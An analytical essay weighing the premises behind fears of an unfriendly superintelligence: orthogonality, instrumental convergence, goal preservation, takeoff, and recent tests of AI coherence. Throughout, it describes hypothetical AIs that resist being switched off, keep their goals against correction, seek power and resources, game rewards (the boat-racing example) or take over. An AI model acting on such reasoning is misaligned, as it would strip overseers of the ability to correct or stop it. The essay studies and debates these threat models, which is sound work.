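# Does the fear of an unfriendly superintelligence rest on unsupported assumptions?

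## What does the argument say, and what does it assume?

The fear of an unfriendly superintelligence is the worry that people will build a machine far more capable than themselves, that its goal will take no account of human beings, and that nobody will be able to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An *unfriendly AI* is one whose goal would be bad for people if it pursued that goal effectively, whether or not it bears them any ill will.

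The worry is decades old and no longer confined to philosophers. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics have long complained that the reasoning behind the worry is thin. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) wrote that, despite some efforts, nobody had investigated its assumptions in detail.

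### From Good's machine to "everyone dies"

I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied the argument's central idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that Müller reprints, Good defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

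Most of the later literature is about that proviso, but Good himself was not warning of a danger. He begins his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. When he mentions the machines that its descendants would design, he asks only, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The best-known example of a machine that is not docile comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, and the machine's top goal turns out to be making paperclips. It starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The machine is very good at what it does and feels no hatred, but its goal leaves people out, and people are in the way. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) notes in a footnote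 that human beings might be a threat to such an agent and are certainly a physical resource.

Paperclips stand in for any goal that assigns no value to human welfare. The problem can also arise when the goal is limited. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that it had really made 32 and that each met the specification, then check again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but if the agent gave up nothing by acquiring resources and had no better use for them, it would keep acquiring more.

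Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that almost any goal would lead to the same problem as the paperclip machine's. His example in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to gather resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text on his website, mentions computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. These aims follow from the goal of playing chess and enough foresight, without anyone programming them in. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the 2008 paper, he says he does not care whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers, as long as it picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

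In what is now the standard vocabulary, playing chess is the robot's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Staying switched on is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues because that helps with something else. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". People tend to forget that last condition, but he was asking for careful design.

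Bostrom then generalized these examples into two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. (By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, a narrow definition that critics object to.) The *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that most final goals give a capable agent reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The first thesis implies that a very clever machine would not necessarily be wise and kind, and the second that a machine with a silly goal would not necessarily keep to itself.

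In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined these with a claim about speed. According to Brundage's (2015) review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bostrom treats the growth of intelligence as effort divided by difficulty, and suggests that growth could jump once the AI supplies the effort itself. One project might then pull so far ahead that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. Bostrom hedged on the timing. In his 2003 paper, he wrote that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. In the book, Brundage reports, he says that a slow passage "cannot be excluded" and that a fast or moderate one deserves to be taken seriously.

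Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hedge much less in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They attribute the danger to the way AI is trained rather than to a programming mistake. Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives the engineers no reliable way to choose what the system ends up pursuing. They conclude that a superintelligence produced with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one. The premises have changed little in sixty years, but the advice has reversed. Good thought that survival depended on building the machine early, and Bostrom, in 2003, thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built it "with great care, as soon as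 possible".

### The premises

Written out as a list, the argument looks like this.

1. Superintelligence is possible. People can build a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.
2. Intelligence does not fix goals. This is the orthogonality thesis: great capability does not bring good aims along with it.
3. The system pursues some goal consistently. What it does adds up to the steady pursuit of an aim across many situations, where it might instead have been a bundle of habits that point in different directions.
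4. Most goals give reason to seek power. This is instrumental convergence, with "power" as shorthand for survival, resources, and freedom from interference.
5. The system keeps its goal, or passes on a different one to a successor. *Goal preservation* is an agent's tendency to stop its own final goal from being changed; Bostrom's name for it is "goal-content integrity". A *successor* is a more capable system that an AI builds, helps to build or turns itself into.
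6. Capability rises too fast for people to correct mistakes. The usual mechanism is *recursive self-improvement*, AI improving AI, with each generation better at making the next. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, fast or slow according to how long it takes.
7. The outcome is extinction. Everyone dies, which is a stronger claim than that people lose control or end up much worse off.

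Premise 1 is that people can build a superintelligence. The argument also relies on an unlisted assumption, that somebody will build one despite the dangers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of the arguments by three philosophers, gives several reasons why somebody might. Some people will not believe in the danger. Companies and governments compete, which leaves less time for safety. A system might also appear safe during development and become dangerous only in use, so its makers would learn of the problem too late.

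*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, divides the argument differently, into four steps drawn from Bostrom's book: superintelligence is likely to arrive within decades or centuries; some superintelligent agent is likely to gain an advantage that no power on Earth can overcome; it would then probably take most of the accessible universe for its own purposes; and those purposes would probably clash with human values. In this version, the word "purposes" covers both consistent pursuit of a goal (premise 3) and what happens to that goal over time (premise 5). These need to be separate premises, because a person can accept that superintelligence is coming and still doubt either one. The essay also argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses and that no single sense makes every step plausible, an objection that applies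 most strongly to premise 2.

Someone who gives each of the seven premises a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up at about 48 per cent for the conclusion. At 80 per cent each, the figure is about 21 per cent. Two people can therefore disagree slightly about every premise and sharply about the conclusion. The calculation can also make the sceptic's case look stronger than it is, because the same outcome may come about even if a premise is false. For instance, if capability rises slowly, people have time to correct mistakes, but they may not use it.

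### Where does the wrong goal come from?

Premise 2 is only that a superintelligence *could* have a bad goal. The argument also needs an explanation of how a real one would come to have such a goal, and people who make the argument tend to conflate two explanations.

In one of them, which we can call the wrong-goal story, people build an AI whose goal is wrong from the start. The paperclip machine is an example. This is a failure of *alignment*, the agreement between a system's goals and its makers' goals. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can happen under reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries things and receives a reward signal that scores the result. One is that the designers reward the wrong thing. In a boat-racing video game, designers rewarded a system for in-game points, which sounds reasonable, but it learned to steer the boat in circles that kept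 collecting points and never won the race.

The other way is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the system learns a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. This can happen even when the reward is entirely correct. Researchers trained an AI to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. Shields helped against the monsters, so it learned to collect shields. When the researchers then put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, even though this was now a waste of effort.

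In the successor story, people build an AI whose goal is acceptable, or nearly so. The AI then improves itself or builds a more capable system, and the new system pursues a different goal. Good's offhand remark about the principles that later machines will devise suggests this possibility. The legal scholar Peter Salib, whom Bales and colleagues cite, worries that an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successors. If Salib is right, solving alignment once is not enough, because people or AIs would have to solve it again for each generation.

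The standard argument for goal preservation counts against this story. Bostrom argues that if your top goal is X, and you think that turning yourself into someone who wants Y would make X less likely, then you will not rationally do it. In 2003 he offered this as good news, because it means that a friendly superintelligence would not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness. The same reasoning implies that a superintelligence built to make paperclips would not give up that goal. Omohundro likewise expects a self-improving system to deliberate very carefully before changing its own code, since a change that subtly altered its goals would, judged by its current goals, ruin its entire future. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* argues that even a system with many exact copies of itself would usually still want to survive, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goal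 than of theirs.

An agent like that has a strong reason not to switch on a successor it cannot vouch for. Salib draws this conclusion, arguing that an AI may treat self-improvement as a risk to avoid.

The two halves of premise 5 rest on different assumptions about the AI. An AI that keeps its goal has to foresee what a change to itself would do and be able to block the changes it does not want. An AI that builds a successor with a different goal either failed to foresee the difference, did not mind it, or was left no choice by its makers. Perhaps an AI could be skilled enough to build a better mind but not to predict what that mind will pursue. People seem to be in roughly that position now. Whether an AI would be too, and would go ahead anyway, is an open question. But anyone who uses goal preservation to show that the paperclip-maker will never relent has to explain why its goal would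 not also be preserved in its successor.

### What would count as support?

Defenders and critics often talk past each other about evidence, because "support" can mean at least three things.

The weakest grade of claim is that something is possible in principle, meaning that it involves no contradiction and no known law of nature forbids it. Bostrom explicitly presents the orthogonality thesis as this kind of claim. He notes that it implies that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, but not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. The thesis also does not establish which goals are likely.

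A claim has a middle grade of support when someone has argued that it is likely, using a chain of reasoning or a formal model which implies that many systems, or the systems people will in fact build, would behave as described. The argument for instrumental convergence is meant to provide this grade of support, since Bostrom claims that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue the same means. Such an argument is only as good as its fit to real machines. Bales and colleagues relay an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that human intentions and training methods will constrain which goals future systems actually have, so facts about goals in general might be true but irrelevant.

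The remaining grade of evidence is observation in a real system. Goal misgeneralisation has this support, because researchers watched the AI with the shields waste time. Such evidence is the hardest to dispute but the easiest to overread, because a small program in a game world can show that a mechanism exists without showing that it would operate, or matter, in a superintelligence. Human extinction can't have this kind of evidence, since nobody would be left to report it.

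Given these grades, a premise is unsupported when the argument requires it to be likely and its defenders have shown only that it is possible. A strong argument can support a premise without observation, but a premise about how AI systems behave should become more or less credible as people test those systems.

How much support the assumptions need depends on the conclusion. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to establish plausibility, not very high probability or proof. They cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent, and a "small but vocal contingent" who consider extinction the default outcome. Müller doubts the assumptions but grants that such high stakes justify discussing the risk even if its probability is very low. Seven premises that are each merely plausible could support a conclusion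 like his, but not the unqualified claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

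## Can a very intelligent system have any goal?

Premises 1 and 2 both depend on what intelligence is. Premise 1 treats it as something a machine could have far more of than any person does, while Premise 2 treats it as a skill that can serve any aim. Each premise sounds reasonable by itself, but some critics think "intelligence" means different things in the two.

### Is there one ladder?

The best-known attempt to define intelligence for any agent, human or not, comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They examined more than 70 existing definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and settled on one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

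Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π (pi), is any rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys. An environment, μ (mu), takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and a number called the reward, which defines the agent's goal. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. A good agent will keep guessing "one" unless the coins turn out to be biased.

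V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect from that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the sum is finite and they don't have to choose how much to discount later rewards. E is the set of all such environments whose workings a computer could in principle calculate, including those that involve chance.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Each environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The sum of the agent's weighted results is its universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon).

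IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very badly on this measure, because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. A crude program that kept a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, gets the maximum score. Humans presumably score well below that.

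The formula gives "more intelligent than a human" a meaning, but it is little use for checking whether a given machine fits that description. No program can calculate K exactly, so Legg and Hutter concede that anyone who wants a score must approximate it. Their weighting is also open to dispute. They justify it by Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting matters here because the fear is about one very complicated environment, the actual world, which has a tiny weight in the formula. Two agents could therefore have almost the same Υ even if only one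 of them could outmanoeuvre every government on Earth.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition implies distances on a scale, and Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Critics reply that there are many ways to assess a mind and none of them is *the* measure of intelligence, so mice, people and a superintelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale.

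Researchers can now use AI models to test that objection. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen to best fit the scores. This allows models that took different tests to be compared. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, Epoch AI finds, the best score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year.

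That does look like a ladder being climbed, but the size of the steps depends on the statistical model. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in cleverness as going from 85 to 100. A rise of fourteen points a year shows that newer models do better on harder tests, but not how much of a mouse-sized gap they have covered.

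Researchers also disagree about whether one number is enough to describe a system's ability. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one statistical study of language models found a single general factor behind their scores, another found two, and a third found three. The blog attributes the disagreement to changes in which systems the researchers tested and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

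A single scale of ability works worst when it has to rank people as well as AI models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds human test-takers to the data. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on hard multiple-choice science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking can reproduce both facts. The researchers therefore rated every test-taker on four abilities instead of one, which predicted left-out scores far better.

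On tests of scientific knowledge, the leading models scored above every group of humans, including committees of experts. The researchers caution that these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science. On abstract puzzles, the models had probably passed the average person but still trailed experts. The data are thin, since the average test-taker had about six scores, and in four of ten runs the best models scored below the average person on the puzzles. The analysis dates from the end of August 2026, and newer models have come out since. The researchers expected the leading models to overtake individual experts on the puzzles by spring 2027.

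Other reports from 2026 are less systematic but also describe uneven abilities. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, on which AI systems seemed to struggle to learn from experience. In his Thanksgiving newsletter, *AI #196*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In the same issue, he called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. In *AI #197*, he judged that OpenAI's latest model had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways. These last two judgments are one heavy user's opinions, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that improves every ability as it increases.

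Chalmers thinks the argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity, and he restates it without the word "intelligence". His version needs an ability that helps in making better systems, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others we care about, such as doing science, creating weapons or taking over the world. He admits that the link is an open question, because abilities that go together in people might not go together in machines.

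Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, superiority in virtually all domains of interest, also demands more than the fear requires. An army can win a war without writing well, and an AI would need to surpass people only at the skills that decide who gets their way. A weakness therefore protects people only if the AI would need the missing skill and could not compensate with others. Poor learning from experience seems more likely to protect us than bad writing, because an AI in conflict with humanity would face situations its training had not covered. But the evidence for this weakness comes from one benchmark, and Epoch's index gives no reason to expect it to last.

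Premise 1 therefore does not need the ladder. Without it, the premise is that people can build a system with a decisive advantage in a particular set of skills. This is a weaker claim than superiority in virtually everything, but it still requires an argument that those skills will arrive together.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

A more serious charge is that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together these are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true if read charitably, but that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes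 both true.

People who claim that superintelligence would escape control imagine something like a human mind, only much better at everything. Müller and Cannon call this *general* intelligence. They distinguish it from *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end, which is what Bostrom means when he defends orthogonality. Legg and Hutter's formula also describes instrumental intelligence, because the reward comes from outside and no term in the formula concerns whether it is worth having. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, no conclusion follows from combining them.

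Suppose we try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. Orthogonality would then mean that a mind better than ours at virtually everything could have any goal, such as counting grains of sand. But people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, occasionally for moral reasons. Someone brought up to count sand could start to wonder why. A superintelligence ought to be better at this kind of reflection than we are, so Müller and Cannon ask what would stop it from questioning its own goal.

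Using instrumental intelligence throughout the argument raises a different problem. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, plays chess and Go better than any human but endangers nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, like Omohundro's chess robot, such a program would have to reason about the world outside the game and recognize that someone could switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. A dangerous AI would have to think like the general, but if it can do that, it is unclear why it couldn't also question whether winning at chess matters.

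Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who fear AI readily assume that it could think things like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that it should kill everyone to improve its chances. They do not seem to assume that it could think some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to grant the program the first kind of thought but not the second.

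Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied to Müller and Cannon within months. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström points out that a thought can be "accessible" to an AI in the sense that the AI can consider it, or in the sense that the AI can end up believing it. A superintelligence can consider anything that we can, including whether killing everyone would be bad, but it need not conclude that it would be. He notes that intelligence makes some thoughts harder to believe, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. For an AI whose only standard of "bad" is "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone is bad only if it leads to fewer wins.

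Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, and leaves open how often it would. But he relies on the argument for goal preservation, that the AI would judge any new goal by its current one, so a paperclip-maker that considered preserving ecosystems instead would usually keep its original goal.

He describes an exception. A stronger AI captures the paperclip-maker and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor threatens to smash the paperclip-maker and destroy any paperclips it finds if the order is refused, and promises to build and maintain a mountain of paperclips if it is obeyed. The paperclip-maker reflects, works out that obeying would give more paperclips, and rewrites its own goal for that reason.

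Häggström is right about the logic. Orthogonality concerns which goals an agent pursues and doesn't limit what it can think about. A fully general intelligence could reflect on its own goals as broadly as it liked and still have any goal. The two premises can therefore use "intelligence" in the same sense, and the argument is valid.

A weakness of Häggström's account of reflection is that it assumes an agent with one clear final goal, by which it judges everything else. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip-maker couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that an AI that switched goals for that reason had never really been a paperclip maximiser. He concedes that this is a bit circular, because whether a mind can have such a fixed final goal is part of the dispute.

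Most people don't seem to have a fixed final goal. Häggström thinks this is because we are unclear about our final goals and so try out various ones, whereas the AI is clear about its own. That may be so, but an AI whose goals emerge from training rather than from explicit programming could be as confused as we are. Reflection might then change its goals. That would not be much comfort, since clever people have reflected hard and ended up with very different aims, some of them monstrous.

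### Would it find out what is right?

Some people think that if there are facts about right and wrong, a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover through reflection that killing everyone is wrong, much as it might discover a theorem, and therefore choose not to do it.

This objection depends on the claims that moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, and that knowing such a truth motivates whoever knows it. Häggström points out that it also depends on a third claim, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what these truths are. He calls the three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute each of them.

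Defenders of orthogonality usually deny that knowing moral truths would motivate a system to follow them. They could also deny that moral truths exist, but they don't need to. Häggström imagines the Go program learning that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments than sparing them would. It could accept this and carry on, because its goal concerns Go and not the Commandments. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, thought that a more rational being would see more clearly what is right and be more strongly moved to do it.

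Bostrom draws on Hume but says his argument does not depend on Hume's view. He argues that it needs only the possibility of an agent with standing desires strong enough to outweigh whatever its moral beliefs recommend. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Hume's view is far from settled and that people may reasonably doubt the assumption about overriding desires as well. That is fair, but people often know what they ought to do and do something else. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would prevent this needs to explain how.

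Even if all of the claims are true, the correct morality might not favour human survival. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that we should bring about as much pleasure as possible. If that is the correct morality, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to convert all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not that arrangement, so we would die. (Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.) Müller and Cannon, who do not advocate human extinction, also think there are arguments that it would be the ethically best outcome. To protect us, an AI would also have to discover morality before it used up the planet.

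Häggström is sceptical of the objection but does not claim to have refuted it. He thinks it deserves some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. That seems right, though reflection might have a few possible end points rather than one or very many. Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, suggested to Häggström a picture in which an AI's goal moves through a space of possible goals until it settles. In this picture, orthogonality means that the goal could settle almost anywhere, and the moral-truth objection means that it could settle in only one place. If there are a few such places, the starting point determines which one the AI reaches, so its makers would need to start it near a good one.

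### From possible to likely

So far, the defenders of orthogonality have shown that a superintelligence *could* have a terrible goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people worried about AI of moving from that modest claim to much bolder ones. One is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. Another is that intelligence and goals are almost entirely independent, so that learning how intelligent an AI is gives you no information about its goals. Showing that a terrible goal is possible lends almost no support to either claim.

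The name may be partly responsible for the confusion, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In the essay's small poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 people chose options about theoretical possibility. These samples are far too small to establish how common the confusion is, but they show that it happens.

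The bolder claims need their own argument, and the usual one starts from the range of goals a superintelligence could have. People need air, food, a narrow range of temperatures and much else, so only a tiny share of those goals would leave us alive and well if something very powerful pursued them to the limit. If intelligence doesn't make those goals more likely, a superintelligence will almost certainly have some other goal. The essay quotes the AI safety communicator Robert Miles, who asks why we should expect to hit such a small target without a specific reason.

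The counting argument has some force, since most goals that anyone could write down do not mention human beings. But a goal that leaves us out is harmful only if pursuing it takes things we need, so the argument already relies on premise 4, the claim that most goals give reason to seek power. There are also infinitely many possible goals, so "most goals" means nothing until we assign each one a weight, a problem Legg and Hutter also had with environments. If simple goals get more weight, a goal like making paperclips counts for more, and Bostrom did suggest that simple goals would be easier to build in. Giving more weight to the goals that engineers are trying to instil could lead to quite a different result.

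The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that training does not draw goals at random. They were answering a narrower version of the argument, about AIs that only pretend to behave well during training, but their reasoning applies more widely. A neural network can fit any set of training examples in many ways, and vastly more of those ways fail on new examples than succeed. If we went by the count alone, we would expect trained networks to be useless outside their training data. In practice they often do well, because the training process strongly favours some solutions over others. We therefore can't work out which outcome training will produce by counting the possible ones.

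*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several reasons why the favoured goals might be good ones. Nearly all developers want an AI that is compatible with human life, and building one may be about as easy as building any other kind. The most practical route to advanced AI may be to copy human brains, which would copy human motives too. Perhaps a system can't model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. The paper takes no position on how likely any of these are, but the list does show, as intended, that the question is open.

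Belrose and Pope's reply rebuts a bad argument for expecting a harmful goal, but it gives no reason to expect a good one. Training rewards behaviour, and engineers cannot tell from good behaviour alone which goal produced it. Training had brought the AI that hoarded shields close to what its makers wanted, so its goal was not random either. In a far more capable system, the harm from a similarly small error in the goal would depend on what the system was willing to do to achieve it.

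## Would an AI with the wrong goal seek power?

An AI with a slightly wrong goal does little harm if it pursues that goal half-heartedly or gives up when somebody objects. The extinction argument therefore needs premise 3, that the system pursues some goal consistently, and premise 4, that most goals would give it reason to seek survival, resources and freedom from interference. Premise 4 depends on premise 3, because a system that doesn't pursue anything consistently has no lasting use for power.

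### Does it have to be a maximiser?

The paperclip machine judges every action by how many paperclips will result. Economists would say it has a *utility function*, a rule that assigns higher numbers to the outcomes it prefers. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the machine multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Five paperclips for certain score 5, and an even chance of twelve or none scores 6, so the machine takes the gamble. An agent that always takes the action with the highest total is maximising *expected utility*.

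People don't behave like this. The usual reason given for thinking an AI would is that any agent that doesn't can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and it has a cup of cocoa. It will pay a penny to swap the cocoa for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for cocoa. It has then lost three pence and is holding the drink it started with, and a trader could keep repeating the cycle.

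If an agent can compare any two outcomes and its preferences never run in a circle, a utility function can represent those preferences. Similar arguments about gambles are supposed to show that only an expected-utility maximiser is safe from sure losses. Yudkowsky concluded in 2015 that any process that optimises an agent hard enough will penalise such losses, and so will leave something that looks like a maximiser.

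The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own proofs but is sceptical of this argument for it, with good reason. The agent loses money only if it meets the trader and fails to see what the trader is doing, and training may never remove a flaw that costs three pence a year. The argument also requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent, whatever their content. An agent whose utility function ranked obeying instructions highest could not be exploited in this way, and it would not aim to run the world.

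The AI researcher Katja Grace points out that people call things "goal-directed" even when they fall far short of maximising a goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees. A cleverer one might also open and close the windows. A machine much further along this spectrum would fund research and buy up mines to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser. That includes every agent that could physically exist, since exact maximisation takes more computation than anything could perform.

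Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing would push it to become more consistent. Buyers do want machines that can pursue an objective on their own, but it isn't clear that they want machines that would go as far as buying mines to achieve it. Grace isn't wholly reassured by this, because humans are pseudo-agents like the robot, and she thinks they are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

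Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that real intelligence needs many values at once. Evolution gave animals many partly independent checks, such as pain, taste, hunger and fear, and humans added social norms. No single score combines them. Heylighen considers their frequent conflicts useful, because an extreme plan that satisfies one check tends to violate another. He thinks language models absorb a similar mixture from human writing. On his account, a model asked to maximise paperclip production would not propose feeding people into the machines, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step.

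Heylighen also argues that an agent with a single goal would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than any computer could examine, and the real world is far less orderly than chess. An agent that tried to eliminate every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then work out how its remedies interfere with one another. Heylighen concludes that a mind has to rule out nearly all possibilities in advance, that only a rich set of values can do this, and that a machine pursuing only one goal would never become competent enough to threaten anyone.

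The computational argument would also imply that chess programs can't play well. They can't examine 10^88 sequences either, yet they beat every human at a game with one goal because they are good at guessing which lines deserve attention. Similarly, a machine doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice that someone could switch it off. The argument from many values is better, since competing concerns would moderate an extreme plan. But those values protect people only if they include concern for people, and if that concern carries enough weight when the machine decides what to do.

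### What do tests of coherence show?

Researchers have started to measure how consistently AI models behave. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by being, in their phrase, "a hot mess". They put the same question to the same model at least 30 times. If it picks the same wrong answer every time, its error is *bias*. If its answers scatter, the error is *variance*. The two add up:

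error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if all the mistakes are consistent and 1 if none are. A model can therefore improve and become more incoherent at the same time. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.20, with 0.10 from variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.08, with 0.06 from variance. The larger model makes far fewer mistakes, but its incoherence is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the small model.

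The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered science and general-knowledge questions, tried to fix real software, and answered questions about how an AI would behave in risky situations. On all of these tasks, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became.

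Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They split each model's attempts at its median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

As the Qwen3 models grew, their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones consistency stayed level or fell. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, a toy version of pursuing a goal. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a determined pursuit of the wrong goal.

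This counts against premise 3, though not heavily. The models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Incoherence also has known remedies. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in proportion to the number averaged. (That is harder for an agent acting in the world, which can't take its actions back and try again.)

A more important limit is that all these tasks had well-chosen targets. Hägele and colleagues say they do not think the training objectives were meaningfully wrong. They worry that if an objective were wrong, the resulting bias would make up most of the error as models improve. The argument about extinction concerns that case, so the finding is best read as evidence that AI models do not become single-minded on their own.

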